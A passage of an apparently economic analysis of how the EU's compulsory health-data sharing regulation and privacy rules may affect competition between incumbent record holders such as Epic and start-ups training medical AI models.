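Entrants have the most to gain from these laws, because the first few million patients improve a model more than the next hundred million. If the trend in the New York experiment on health records continued, a model trained on 50 million patients, the population of a large European country, would have an AUC within about 0.01 of that expected from training on Comet's 106 million. Access to one large country's records could therefore remove most of the advantage Epic gets from having more patients, if the records were as detailed and consistently coded as those in Cosmos.

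The EU regulation also lets large companies apply and doesn't limit how much data they may request, although countries may charge less to microenterprises, universities and public bodies. A big AI company can afford lawyers for the application, staff to clean up differently coded records, and large amounts of computing. It may also bring its own datasets into the secure environment and combine them with the shared ones. An incumbent with exclusive records could do the same, and would then have the same shared data as its rivals plus its own records. But it would usually gain less from the shared data because it already has plenty.

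Having to train inside the secure environment might hold large companies back, because they can't copy the records into their own data centres and a national health agency is unlikely to have the tens of thousands of processors that the biggest models use. Medical models such as Curiosity and RAVEN are far smaller, so a start-up could probably do useful work with ordinary hardware.

Compulsory sharing may also reduce the incentive to collect data. A European holder can recover the cost of preparing data for a request, but not the cost of gathering it or the price a drug company would have paid for a licence. Hospitals will keep records anyway, because they need them to treat patients and get paid. Companies that pay to link tumour sequences with survival, or to have experts label scans, are more likely to cut back. The EU has also given entrants four years' notice, and in Hagiu and Wright's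 model, entrants who expect to receive data later may compete less hard for customers now.

Most of Myriad's competitors shared their variant classifications voluntarily, so the law doesn't always have to force disclosure. But companies that compete on exclusive records have much less reason to pool them.

Privacy rules can work against entrants even when lawmakers intend the opposite. Under the EU regulation, a company that gets its permit early keeps the data of people who opt out later, but companies that apply after the opt-out can't get that data. US companies that already hold de-identified records can keep using them, while a newcomer has to win approval from each hospital's lawyers. The best evidence of this effect comes from advertising and web technology. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, just after the EU's main privacy law took effect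 in 2018, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The market became 17% more concentrated, largely because sites kept Google and Facebook. These effects had faded overall by the end of that year, but they persisted in advertising.

Other rules have helped incumbents. The Source on Healthcare notes that Epic grew partly because federal programmes paid hospitals to buy record systems that met technical requirements only a few companies could satisfy. A complicated application process for data could similarly favour experienced applicants. Finland has run a central permit authority for health data, Findata, since 2020, and researchers there have complained about its fees and delays. A year's delay is harder on a start-up than on a university, because the start-up may run out of its investors' money while it waits.

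No one can yet measure how the European law affects competition, because data holders don't have to supply anything before 2029. The regulation requires each access body to report every two years who applied, how many days they waited and how many AI products they developed with the data. If the first reporting period also starts in 2029, the first reports will be due in 2031.
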